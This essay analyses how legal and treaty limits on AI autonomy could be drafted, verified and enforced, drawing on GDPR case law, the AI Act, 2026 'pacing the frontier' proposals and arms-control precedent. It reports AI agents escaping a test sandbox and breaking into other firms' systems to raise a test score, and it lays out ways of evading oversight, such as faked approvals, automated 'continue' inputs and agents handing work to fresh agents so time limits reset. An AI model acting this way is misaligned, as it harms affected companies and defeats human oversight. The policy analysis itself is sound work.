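# Verifying and enforcing limits on AI autonomy when someone cheats

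## What an autonomy limit would restrict, and who might break it

The autonomy of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the degree to which it chooses and carries out actions without a human deciding on them. An autonomy limit is a legal or treaty rule that caps or bans this autonomy. A few laws already contain narrow limits, and in 2026 the heads of leading AI companies began to call for broader ones, including a limit on AI systems that help build their own successors. Anyone who writes such a rule has to plan for parties that accept it in public and ignore it in private.

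Suppose five companies run AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act through software tools or machines. The agents repair faults in other firms' software, and the companies agree that a person must approve every change an agent makes to a live system. A typical job takes 400 changes. The agent needs 20 seconds to make each one, and an employee needs three minutes to read and approve it, so the job lasts about 22 hours and the agent is busy for little more than two of them. After a few months, one company alters a setting so that its software approves the changes automatically, while the approval record still names an employee. Its agents now finish in a tenth of the time. Its customers are pleased, and nobody outside the company can see that the setting was altered.

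That company is a defector, meaning a firm, state or group that breaks an autonomy limit, openly or in secret, while others keep to it. Its records show only nominal approval, in which a human signs off on paper but does not affect the outcome.

### Why the same model can run either way

An agent is built around a model, a very large set of numbers (its parameters) that turns an input, usually text, into an output. Training is the computation that produces or changes a model, and for the strongest models it occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model. In this field, "compute" means both the chips and the calculation they perform.

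An agent runs inference in a loop. Ordinary software sends the model a description of the goal and everything that has happened so far. The model returns a proposed action, such as a command to edit a file. The software executes the command, adds the result to the description and repeats the process until the job is done. Human approval, where it exists, is a pause in the software between proposal and execution. Removing the pause takes a few lines of code and doesn't change the model's parameters or the work the chips do for each step. The chips sit idle less often without the pause, but a company with many customers fills idle time with other jobs anyway.

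An inspector with a complete copy of the model could find out what it can do alone and still not know whether it was working alone on a given day. Training gives an inspector more evidence, because a large run ties up many chips in one place and leaves a new model behind. But the difference between training a model and using it is less clear than it used to be, because developers now train models partly by having them attempt tasks and scoring the attempts, which takes a great deal of inference.

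### Writing the rule, detecting a breach, responding to it

People who argue about autonomy limits often treat an answer to one problem as if it settled two others. Some conclude that a limit is enforceable because advanced chips are large, expensive and countable, but that only helps with detecting violations. Others conclude that a limit is unenforceable because nobody can define a meaningful human decision, which is a problem with drafting the limit.

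For the five companies, drafting the rule means deciding what counts as approval. An employee might approve a plan of 400 changes once at the start, or click through all 400 at two seconds each, and the current agreement doesn't address either case. Detecting a breach requires verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping to a rule. Here the evidence might be the approval record, the speed of the work or an unhappy engineer's account. Enforcement is whatever others then do to stop, punish or reverse the breach. A regulator could have a precise rule and a signed confession but lack the power to do more than publish a critical letter.

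The response window is the time enforcers have between detecting a breach and the point when its effects can no longer be undone. If a company's agents broke the limit while repairing software, the window is long, because a court can order refunds years later. If the agents were designing a more capable model, the window may be very short, because a fine does not remove the model.

### Four kinds of defector

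A company that cheats its own regulator, like the one in the example, is the easiest kind of defector to deal with. Its government wants the rule kept and can use its ordinary powers over firms to demand documents, question staff under oath, send inspectors and prosecute directors. The company has secrecy and a strong motive on its side. The title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to the standard model of that motive, in which all players would be better off if everyone held back, but each does best by being the only one who doesn't.

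A second company might do the same thing under a government that would rather not know, perhaps because the company is a national champion or the armed forces are its largest customer. Even without a conspiracy, a small inspectorate told not to damage the industry will produce clean reports in good faith. Foreign governments will have those reports and a law on the books, but no right to enter the building. They have to rely on intelligence, trade data and whatever former employees tell them, and their remedies, diplomacy and sanctions, are slow.

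States can also defect, either by running agents in a military or intelligence facility or by giving notice and openly leaving a treaty. No authority has the power over a state that a regulator has over a firm, and states have money, secure sites and experience in keeping secrets. It is unclear how much a state gains from others' restraint. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a purely American slowdown would slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil (train their own models on the outputs of) and less advanced algorithms to steal. This argument holds only to the extent that the defecting state is behind.

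Small groups that answer to no regulator and belong to no treaty might also break a limit. They don't have to train a model, because they can use an open-weight one, whose developer has published the parameters so that anyone with suitable chips can run it. They write their own loop to run the model, so they avoid any approval step the developer built into its own product. Such models were already the subject of a policy dispute in the summer of 2026, when supporters of open weights circulated a public letter. Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had not signed it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of models "misused to carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks", but said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights.

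All four of these choose to break the limit, but a company can also break one by accident. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a sealed test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of at least two other companies, including Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios, the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. No human had decided on any of the attacks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training. A rule that punished only deliberate evasion would not have covered this incident.

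### The limits that AI companies asked for in 2026

A week after that disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the day of publication, 28 July. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported more than 1,200 a day later, and Willison reported 1,324 on 2 August. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed.

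The signatories wanted the US government to support international work on the techniques and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in a phrase that Lifland and colleagues quote. Automated AI development means AI systems designing and training their successors. The signatories asked for the ability to slow this work, without a commitment to use it. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed, as saying that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown that would still leave progress much faster than it is today.

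OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. In its statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it acknowledged that AI might one day speed up frontier development so much that the world would need to pace it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down sooner. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, the OpenAI incident made him worry about what a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could do. He thought that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies and governments in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress,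 and that the United States seek coordination with authoritarian governments while "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

Other companies responded quickly. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span. Washington was less receptive, and PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes the warnings as running into "political intransigence" there.

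On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into an outline for legislation with five principles. With the detail that Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, adds, they come to this:

1. Companies would assess the risks of every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, as well as at release, and would disclose serious incidents.
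2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit the models, with power to block a release or an internal training run.
3. Outside evaluators would have employee-like access inside the companies.
4. A speed limit would prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, Amodei's term for models that build their successors with no human intervention or understanding.
5. An agency would pace the frontier by blocking models that pass a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security.

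The speed limit bears most directly on autonomy. Amodei treats AI's part in AI research as a spectrum. At one end are chores that companies have given models for years, such as writing code to filter data. At the other is a model that builds its successor alone, which he says does not exist yet but may soon. To draw a line, he proposes a waiting period, "set at perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", during which nobody may use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. An inspector would check a date and how the model was used, without having to measure how much a human decided.

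Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of 14 days for itself, and Parekh reports that it also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days reflects the pressure on laboratories to keep pace with one another and satisfy investors. Anthropic believes in the longer wait but will not observe it alone, which illustrates why the rule would need enforcing.

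The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calculates in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that if six more generations of models separate the present from the point of no return, a 14-day wait for each adds up to 84 days. He thinks six may be a gross overestimate, and that a company in Anthropic's position should stop whether or not its rivals do. With the proposed legal wait, the total would be 360 to 540 days, roughly the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped in September to gain. But both totals assume that no progress happens during a wait. The rule bars one new model from capabilities research, while human researchers and the previous model can carry on, so the real delay would be smaller.

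Other critics doubt the plan for different reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that federal law should let states go further and should not weaken liability, but rejects the premise that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning regulation that ends up serving the firms it regulates. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, written before the November essay, complained that no one knew what pacing meant in practice and warned that limits on inputs such as compute would be easy to game. Amodei had floated a cap on research compute in September, but by November he preferred capability thresholds, arguing that they reward making models safer (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*).

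It is unclear how high those thresholds would be. Anthropic's earlier draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, would have blocked models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The November outline appears to go further. Within hours of Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders published their own, calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Parekh observes that they specified no government role, waiting period or enforcement.

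When Anthropic first suggested a global slowdown, it acknowledged that laboratories would need a credible way to show they had slowed, Scientific American reported. Its 14-day wait shows why that could be difficult. During those two weeks, the company's staff may not use the new model for research that makes future models more capable, but they may use it for safety and security work. Both kinds of work can involve writing and running similar code with the same model and chips, and they differ in what the researchers want the results for.

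## How a law or treaty could define autonomy

Inspectors cannot observe what a researcher wants a result for, so a limit that outsiders are to verify must be based on something that leaves evidence. Drafters have little to copy from. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compared eleven descriptions of agentic AI by governments, international bodies, researchers and a bank, and found no binding legal definition in wide use.

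Four kinds of wording look possible. An approval rule requires a person to approve each consequential action. A run limit caps how long an agent may work without human input. A reserved list names actions that only people may take. A workload cap limits how much AI work one person may be responsible for.

### The approval rule

Osmond and Jego describe autonomy as "the absence of a human confirmation step" between a model's output and the software that acts on it. If that is right, an inspector can look for the step in the code. They can then pick actions from the log and ask who approved each one, when, and what that person had on the screen.

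A law that requires an agent to pause for human approval has to specify the right kind of pause. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes checkpoints, where the agent always pauses at a fixed step, from escalation, where it stops only when it judges that it should not go on alone. An auditor can find every checkpoint in advance. Escalation is much harder to audit, because a log might have no escalations either because the work was routine or because the agent missed the cases that mattered. A law that accepted escalation as approval would let the agent determine when a human decides.

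"Consequential" also needs a definition. Safin and Balta sort an agent's actions by how hard they are to undo: drafts and pending records are easy to reverse, while payments and final submissions are not. An inspector could go through the list of tools an agent holds and mark the ones that commit its owner to something, which is easier than arguing about how important a given change was. But whether an action is reversible depends on the system it affects. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) count a change to stored program code as reversible and a command to a chemical plant as irreversible. They also describe jobs that fill gaps in a database, which engineers can undo, though the jobs may corrupt other data before anyone notices.

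Taken literally, the rule would outlaw software that blocks a stolen bank card within a fraction of a second, because blocking a card is consequential for its holder. Few people would want the block to wait for a clerk's approval.

A company could satisfy the rule on paper by automating approvals, as in the earlier example, or by having an employee approve a whole plan once. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) distinguish goal autonomy, which stays with the user, from solution autonomy, the freedom to choose the means. A single approval of a 400-step plan covers the goal and perhaps an outline of the means. If the agent can revise the plan as it goes, the approval covers less and less of what it does.

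### The run limit

A law could require an agent to stop after an hour unless a person gives it new input. An inspector could easily check compliance by finding the longest gap between human inputs in the log. But time is a poor measure of how much an agent does. At 20 seconds a change, one repair agent makes 180 changes in an hour, ten agents in parallel make 1,800, and faster chips raise both figures. A limit on steps wouldn't depend on speed, but a single step could be anything from correcting a spelling mistake to launching a program that makes ten thousand edits.

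The rule would also restrict the wrong agents. Safin and Balta give the example of an agent that scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings on an internal dashboard. It can read its sources but not alter them, and a supervisor looks at the output. That agent could run safely for months, but a one-hour limit would forbid it while allowing a 50-minute break-in to someone else's network.

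A limit on time without human input would be easy to evade. An employee, or a script in the employee's name, could send the word "continue" every 59 minutes. To prevent this, drafters would have to define human input as something that could have changed what the agent did next, and an inspector would then have to judge the quality of a human decision, much as under the approval rule. An agent could also write notes on its progress and start a second agent, which would read the notes and continue the work with the time count back at zero. Drafters could prevent this by counting an agent and everything it starts as one run.

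### The reserved list

A list of decisions reserved for people might include starting a training run above a certain size, authorising the release of a model, or giving an AI agent control of weapons. The American and Chinese presidents set a loose diplomatic precedent in November 2024, when they affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

This approach is attractive because such events are few and hard to hide completely. For each event, an inspector can ask who made the decision, what that person had read and whether anyone in the room could have refused. A company might face only a handful of these decisions a year, so the responsible person could spend days on each, and it would be obvious if they hadn't prepared at all.

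Size thresholds cause most of the difficulty. Online shops automatically retrain their recommendation software every night, and email providers do the same with spam filters, so a list with no threshold would catch thousands of harmless firms. But if there is a threshold, a company can split one large training run into several small ones to stay under it, or keep extending an old run so that it never counts as starting a new one.

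A company could also obey the reserved list while AI systems do nearly all of its research. Agents could choose the training data, write the code and pick the settings, and an executive could then read a two-page summary and authorise the run. The list preserves a human veto at a few moments, which is worth having, but it does little to slow automated AI research. Amodei's proposed waiting period avoids that problem because it applies whoever is in charge.

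### The workload cap

A law might cap workload at 200 agent actions a day for each named person. An inspector would divide the number of actions by the number of people, without measuring how well those people pay attention. Similarly, a school can comply with a limit on class size without anyone measuring the teacher's attention.

Many ordinary businesses would immediately fail this test. A payment processor with a few hundred employees handles millions of automatic transactions a day, and a volunteer who maintains free software may set off thousands of automatic checks with one change. Lawmakers would have to exempt conventional software and then say how an agent differs from it. They could use Osmond and Jego's distinction, which treats the loop as the mark of an agent.

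If a law or treaty limits AI actions per responsible person, a company can cheat by listing people who do no oversight, such as a receptionist or contractors who never open the action log. It can also bundle 50 edits into one script and count it as one action. Measuring the amount of inference instead of counting actions would solve the bundling problem, and hardware checks might provide that measurement, but it would not show who was responsible for the work.

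### Why a scale of autonomy makes a poor legal test

Instead of choosing among these rules, a legislature could adopt a graded scale of autonomy and ban everything above a certain level. Carmakers already use a scale for self-driving that the Society of Automotive Engineers drew up. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed five levels in 2025, named after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

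Zheng and colleagues argue that most autonomy scales confuse what a system can do with what it is allowed to do. A junior engineer, for example, may be able to shut down a pump but still need permission to do it. Their scheme rates each system separately for capability (C1 to C5) and permission (A1 to A5), and the capability rating limits how high the permission rating can be.

| Level | What the system can do (C) | What the company allows it to do (A) |
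|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return a result when a person calls it | Carry out single tasks on request |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help with decisions | Recommend, while people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to finish a task that people define | Act under supervision, with approval, a way to reverse the action or a safeguard |
| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed constraints, with no approval of single actions |
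| 5 | Run an entire operation independently | Act under policies that people set in advance |

ExxonMobil has applied the ratings to two systems. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can handle open-ended work (C4), but the company runs it at A3 so that a supervisor approves the consequential repairs. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks itself (C3), but it only advises (A2), because nobody can take back wrongly sized equipment once it is down a well.

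A scale based on permission is sensible for a company's own policy. Managers can tighten or loosen permission without retesting the system, and legal and engineering staff get a shared vocabulary. The scale becomes a problem when it has to bind someone who doesn't want to comply.

The company sets its own permission level. The level depends on whether the risk is acceptable, which ExxonMobil judges with its own questionnaire. Zheng and colleagues accept that other organisations may set different boundaries between levels or use a different number of them, and they leave the study of how much these judgments vary to future work. A court, however, needs independent assessors to assign the same level to the same system.

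The scales also disagree with one another. An agent that pauses for approval before consequential actions is at level 4 on the Feng scale, as Safin and Balta adapt it. On the ExxonMobil scale it would be at A3, because A4 begins when humans no longer approve individual actions. A treaty that banned level 4 would therefore ban this agent under the Feng scale, but under the ExxonMobil scale it would allow the agent as long as it kept asking for approval. Any cut-off also leaves out agents just below it. Osmond and Jego warn that rules aimed only at levels 4 and 5 would create a safe harbour for level 3 agents, which already plan and carry out many steps with outside tools.

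Some critics call the whole idea of levels of autonomy a fallacy because, they say, an agent differs from a chatbot in structure (the loop) and not in degree. That seems to go too far. Once the loop exists, a person may approve every step, one in ten or none, and those differences of degree would matter to a law.

Even perfectly accurate ratings of a system's capability and permitted autonomy would not show how the company actually ran the system, which matters most to an inspector. A capability test measures what the system could do, and the register records the autonomy level it is permitted. If a company runs a C4 system at A4 when the register has it at A3, only evidence of how the company ran it on a particular day can show the breach. The ExxonMobil method's practice of rating cooperating agents together would still be worth putting into a law, because it would stop a company from registering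 ten modest components and deploying them as one very autonomous system.

### How courts have read "solely automated"

European judges have spent several years on a narrower version of this problem. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed, with safeguards, when a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee approve each decision with a click.

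The leading judgment is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after the German agency in the case, which sells credit scores. A woman, OQ, failed to get a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers, such as banks, made the decisions. The referring German court had found that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score is too low.

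The CJEU held that where a score plays a "determining role" in granting credit, producing the score is itself an automated decision. One reason was that if only the bank's final act counted, the agency would escape the rule by calling its score preparatory, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody affected complains.

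A drafter of an autonomy limit could borrow this test, which is based on how the machine's output affects the result, even when a person signs off. If people approve almost all of an agent's proposals without real scrutiny, the agent is deciding. But a high approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because a careful reviewer who checks a very reliable agent will also approve nearly everything. To tell the two apart, an inspector would need more evidence, such as whether reviewers catch a few deliberately wrong proposals slipped into the queue.

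In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already considered the role of human sign-off, in three linked cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Four drivers had lost their Uber accounts over alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber told the court that software had flagged the drivers and that two members of its risk team had then made the final decision, under a protocol that required them to consider other facts too.

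For three of the drivers, the court treated the decision as solely automated anyway. Uber had not explained how the employees had influenced the outcome, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. The court said these reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Turner 2023). The fourth driver had a personal interview before losing the account, which was enough to make real human involvement plausible.

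The judges did this by asking Uber to show that the two employees had made a difference, without establishing what the employees had thought or how long they had taken. Putting the burden of proof on the company fits the GDPR, which requires companies to be able to demonstrate their compliance, and it is probably the most useful thing an autonomy limit could copy. Under such a rule, a company with a tidy approval record would still lose if it had no evidence that any approver ever changed anything.

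Access to evidence also mattered. According to WageIndicator's April 2023 entry on the Ola case, the drivers wanted to see the company's fraud probability score, their earning profiles and the way it allocated rides. Uber pleaded trade secrecy, but Eurofound, an EU agency that tracks working conditions, reports that the court rejected this as a reason for withholding information that would explain the decisions.

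Enforcement has since grown much heavier. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for suspending drivers over suspected fraud, and for suspending or permanently removing them over low customer ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French authority that cooperated in the case, cites the "complete absence of human intervention". Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, for Reuters, reports that Uber said it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews. The case began with a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. A six-year process is tolerable when the remedy is money for drivers, but it would be far too slow if the breach were an AI agent training its successor.

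Another claim will test how small a decision can be and still fall under Article 22. In a 2026 class action, the Dutch foundation WIE International argues that Uber breaks the article each time its software sets a driver's pay for a ride or chooses who gets the ride. These choices are minor and number in the millions, so they resemble an AI agent's steps much more than a refused loan does. If the claim succeeds, the Dutch courts will have to say what counts as human involvement at that volume.

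The authorities allow machines to sort cases for people. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), the Dutch regulator, advised that public bodies may use software to select cases for checking if they have first examined and dealt with the risk of discrimination, and if a person then assesses each case with "meaningful human intervention". The difference between this and a SCHUFA score is how often the person goes along with the selection.

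The European Commission proposed amending Article 22 in a package of simplifications to digital law. The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that the amended text would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among member states left the change out, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' negotiating position on 21 October, but that position is not yet law.

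Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions about individuals, so it normally doesn't apply to an agent that rewrites a company's software or trains a model. An autonomy limit could still use the courts' method of testing human involvement.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that score credit or manage workers, to build them so that people can oversee them while they are in use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it. For remote biometric identification, which includes face recognition in crowds, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Uber also had two people sign off, so the number of signatures alone is weak evidence of real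 oversight.

None of these duties binds anyone yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Systems embedded in products have until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry trade association.

Even then, Article 14 will not restrict the use of AI that worries Amodei, because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system reaches the market. The amended text, which the law firm Osborne Clarke published as *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps that exemption. Article 14 therefore does not require a human overseer for a laboratory whose agents design its next model.

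Where the duty does apply, Reed and colleagues doubt that it will be more than a formality. A regulator can confirm that a company wrote the documents and appointed the staff without judging whether oversight works. They think oversight is meaningful only if reviewers can see what the system is doing, know enough to assess it, and have both the authority to stop it and the practical capacity to act. They also point out that companies have an incentive to monitor their AI less, since close monitoring produces evidence against them and little monitoring lets them plead ignorance. Any law that relies on review times would therefore have to make companies record them.

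### Four hundred approvals an hour

Suppose the company now sends 400 of the repair agents' changes an hour to the employee who approves them, which leaves nine seconds for each. Reading a change properly took three minutes in the original example, so a conscientious reviewer could manage 20 an hour.

Whether this breaks the approval rule depends on how the rule is worded. If the law defines approval as a recorded act by a named person, the company complies. If approval has to be capable of affecting the outcome, the company is probably breaking the rule, although the average time per change doesn't prove it. Perhaps 380 of the 400 changes each hour are trivial and take two seconds each. That uses less than 13 minutes and leaves about 2 minutes 20 seconds for each of the other 20, which is almost enough for a proper reading. An inspector would need to know how long the reviewer spent on each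 change and what the change did.

The company would not breach the run limit, because no agent works for more than a few dozen seconds before a human responds. It could cite its nine-second responses as proof of unusually close supervision. It would not breach the reserved list either, unless one of the 400 items is on it. If one of those items were a model release, the nine-second response would be strong evidence against the company, because people would expect such a decision to take at least a morning.

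Only the workload cap can be shown to be violated from the number of actions alone. If the limit is 20 consequential actions an hour, the company's 400 an hour is twenty times the legal rate, and proving the violation doesn't require knowing what the reviewer was thinking.

Some human reviewers appear to have spent much less than nine seconds on a decision. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, after software flagged a mismatch between diagnosis and treatment. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. One former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 at a time in around ten seconds. Cigna disputed the account and said the system existed to speed up payment for routine tests.

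Every one of those denials had a doctor's name on it, so they would all have met a rule that required only a qualified human's signature. A test like the Amsterdam one would have required Cigna to show what the doctors had contributed. Under a workload cap, the claims data alone would have shown that the volume was too high. The repair company's cheapest way around the cap would be to add 19 names to the rota, and an inspector would then need to find out whether those 19 people had looked at anything.

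## The case that autonomy is too easy to hide

Sceptics of autonomy limits think outsiders have very little to go on except a company's own records, and a company that is cheating chooses what goes into them. For example, an inspector who divides 400 changes by the number of names on a rota to find the number of changes per person is relying on the company's own figures.

### A limit with nothing to count

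Arms inspectors have usually looked for objects, such as missiles, warships or stocks of enriched uranium. Autonomy is a way of using a system, so a breach doesn't create a new object. The repair company's approval step is a software setting, and the company can switch it back on before an inspector arrives.

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called this problem invisibility. AI runs without visible markers, so an observer cannot easily tell whether a person or a program controls a function. Mittelsteadt argued that verification is also hard because machine learning produces software that even very good engineers cannot read, and because states and companies are reluctant to reveal which of their systems use AI, let alone how those systems work.

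Reading everything the model wrote would not show whether it acted autonomously either. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the same computation can be lawful or unlawful depending on who wants it. A model that searches a program for security holes produces the same text for the program's owner as for an attacker. The problem is worse with autonomy, because a command reads the same whether or not a person has approved it.

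A party to an autonomy limit also has to prove that it is not doing something. A state can prove that it has some AI capability by demonstrating it, as Harack and colleagues note, but it would struggle to show that no team anywhere in the country is doing a particular kind of work. The repair company can show an inspector a room full of employees carefully reading changes, but it cannot show that it has no other room where changes go unread. The inspector would also need to know what happens in the first room on days without a visit.

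Inspectors in other fields ask for declarations, check them, and look for anything left out. They also track an input in limited supply, because the more of it they account for, the less remains for hidden activity. Sceptics object to each of these methods when applied to AI autonomy. A declaration that people approve an agent's actions describes conduct, which can change within the hour. An unapproved run leaves few traces to find. The obvious limited input is compute, but approved and unapproved runs both use it.

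### Missile silos and fermenters

Much of this is also true of technologies that states have managed to control, so the sceptics need to explain why autonomy is different. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, and asked why arms control had worked for some and failed for others. Almost all of these technologies have civilian counterparts, so civilian use alone could not explain the difference. Vaynman and Volpe proposed two variables to explain it.

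Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on whether the two look different, whether they require different development work, whether their owners deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, states need more monitoring to catch a cheat.

Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. It tends to be high when a technology has many uses and each extra unit is cheap. When integration is high, monitoring is more intrusive, because an inspector who comes to check one thing sees many others.

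| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | Long-range ballistic missiles: the technology puts few obstacles in the way of agreement | Aircraft and warships: states rely on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: states accept intrusive inspections of a narrow set of sites | Drones, cyber weapons, space weapons: almost no agreements |

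Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone", where a state must inspect its rival closely to trust it but cannot safely allow the same inspection in return.

Missiles were easier to distinguish from civilian technology than biological weapons are. In the 1970s, American and Soviet silos sat underground at isolated ranges, while civilian space rockets stood above ground at launch centres that looked nothing like them, so people could tell the two apart in satellite images. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) compares this with a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, in a factory that may be full of valuable processes unrelated to any weapon. The treaty that bans biological weapons still has no standing international system of verification. Daley adds that ordinary politics also played a part, including disputes over commercial secrets and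 export controls.

AI autonomy resembles the fermenter, but its permitted and prohibited forms are probably even harder to tell apart. Supervised and unsupervised agents look identical, need no separate development, and run in the same places, and converting one to the other takes only as long as changing a setting. Vaynman and Volpe note that a navy could once make a metal warship look like a merchant vessel, but only with alterations that made it a poorer warship. An AI company gives up nothing to disguise an unsupervised agent, which is faster than a supervised one.

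Agents are already integrated into work such as repairing software, looking after drilling data and scanning new laws, and running one more copy of an agent costs little. An inspector checking whether people really made the decisions would have to see what was on their screens, including customers' code and the company's own research. Autonomy therefore falls in the dead zone, where an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also expose too much confidential information.

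The placement depends on an analogy, however. Vaynman and Volpe measured the difference between military and civilian use, whereas an autonomy limit separates two uses that may both be civilian and occur within the same firm. They scored the technologies by qualitative judgement, held other causes constant and did not claim that technology decides the outcome.

It also matters which activity a limit covers. AI agents are used everywhere, but automated AI research at the frontier happens in a handful of companies. In that respect it is more like nuclear technology, whose civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart but which is confined, and states have let foreign inspectors into nuclear plants for decades. The obstacle, as Daley observes, is that one cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes at once. A law could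 require companies to do their AI research on separate machines. The research would be no easier to classify, but an inspector would see fewer unrelated secrets. Given the two variables, this is probably the best prospect for a limit.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Early in 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but every inspection was also an opportunity to spy. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors.

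Daley thinks AI would turn this kind of bargaining into a loop. A state that fears espionage restricts what it discloses. Its rival becomes less certain and asks for more access, which makes the fear worse. Better analytical software doesn't break the loop, because software that finds a forbidden computation in a stream of data can also find other information there. Even a series of bare compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a state that hands them over must also consider what future AI systems could extract from the stored copies.

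Daley accepts some AI limits. For now, he defends monitoring large training runs, because a run that needs thousands of chips and a great deal of power is reasonably visible and gives some warning before the model is finished. But he concedes that models can gain new abilities during inference, without a new training run, and agents do their work during inference.

### Two attempts to rate the tools

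In a report published through the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in July 2025, Harack and colleagues rated how far states could verify six kinds of international AI agreement, both immediately and after five years of serious effort. They rated verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons "very limited" now and "limited" after five years. For rules on computations in data centres, the rating rose from "no" to "yes" over the same period.

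The assumptions were deliberately pessimistic. Developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. Better algorithms would rapidly raise what a given amount of compute could do. Armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and treaties might have to cover that work too. A method that works under all four assumptions should also work under easier conditions, so a "yes" is some evidence that the method would work, but a "limited" is weaker evidence because it may reflect the assumptions as much as the technology.

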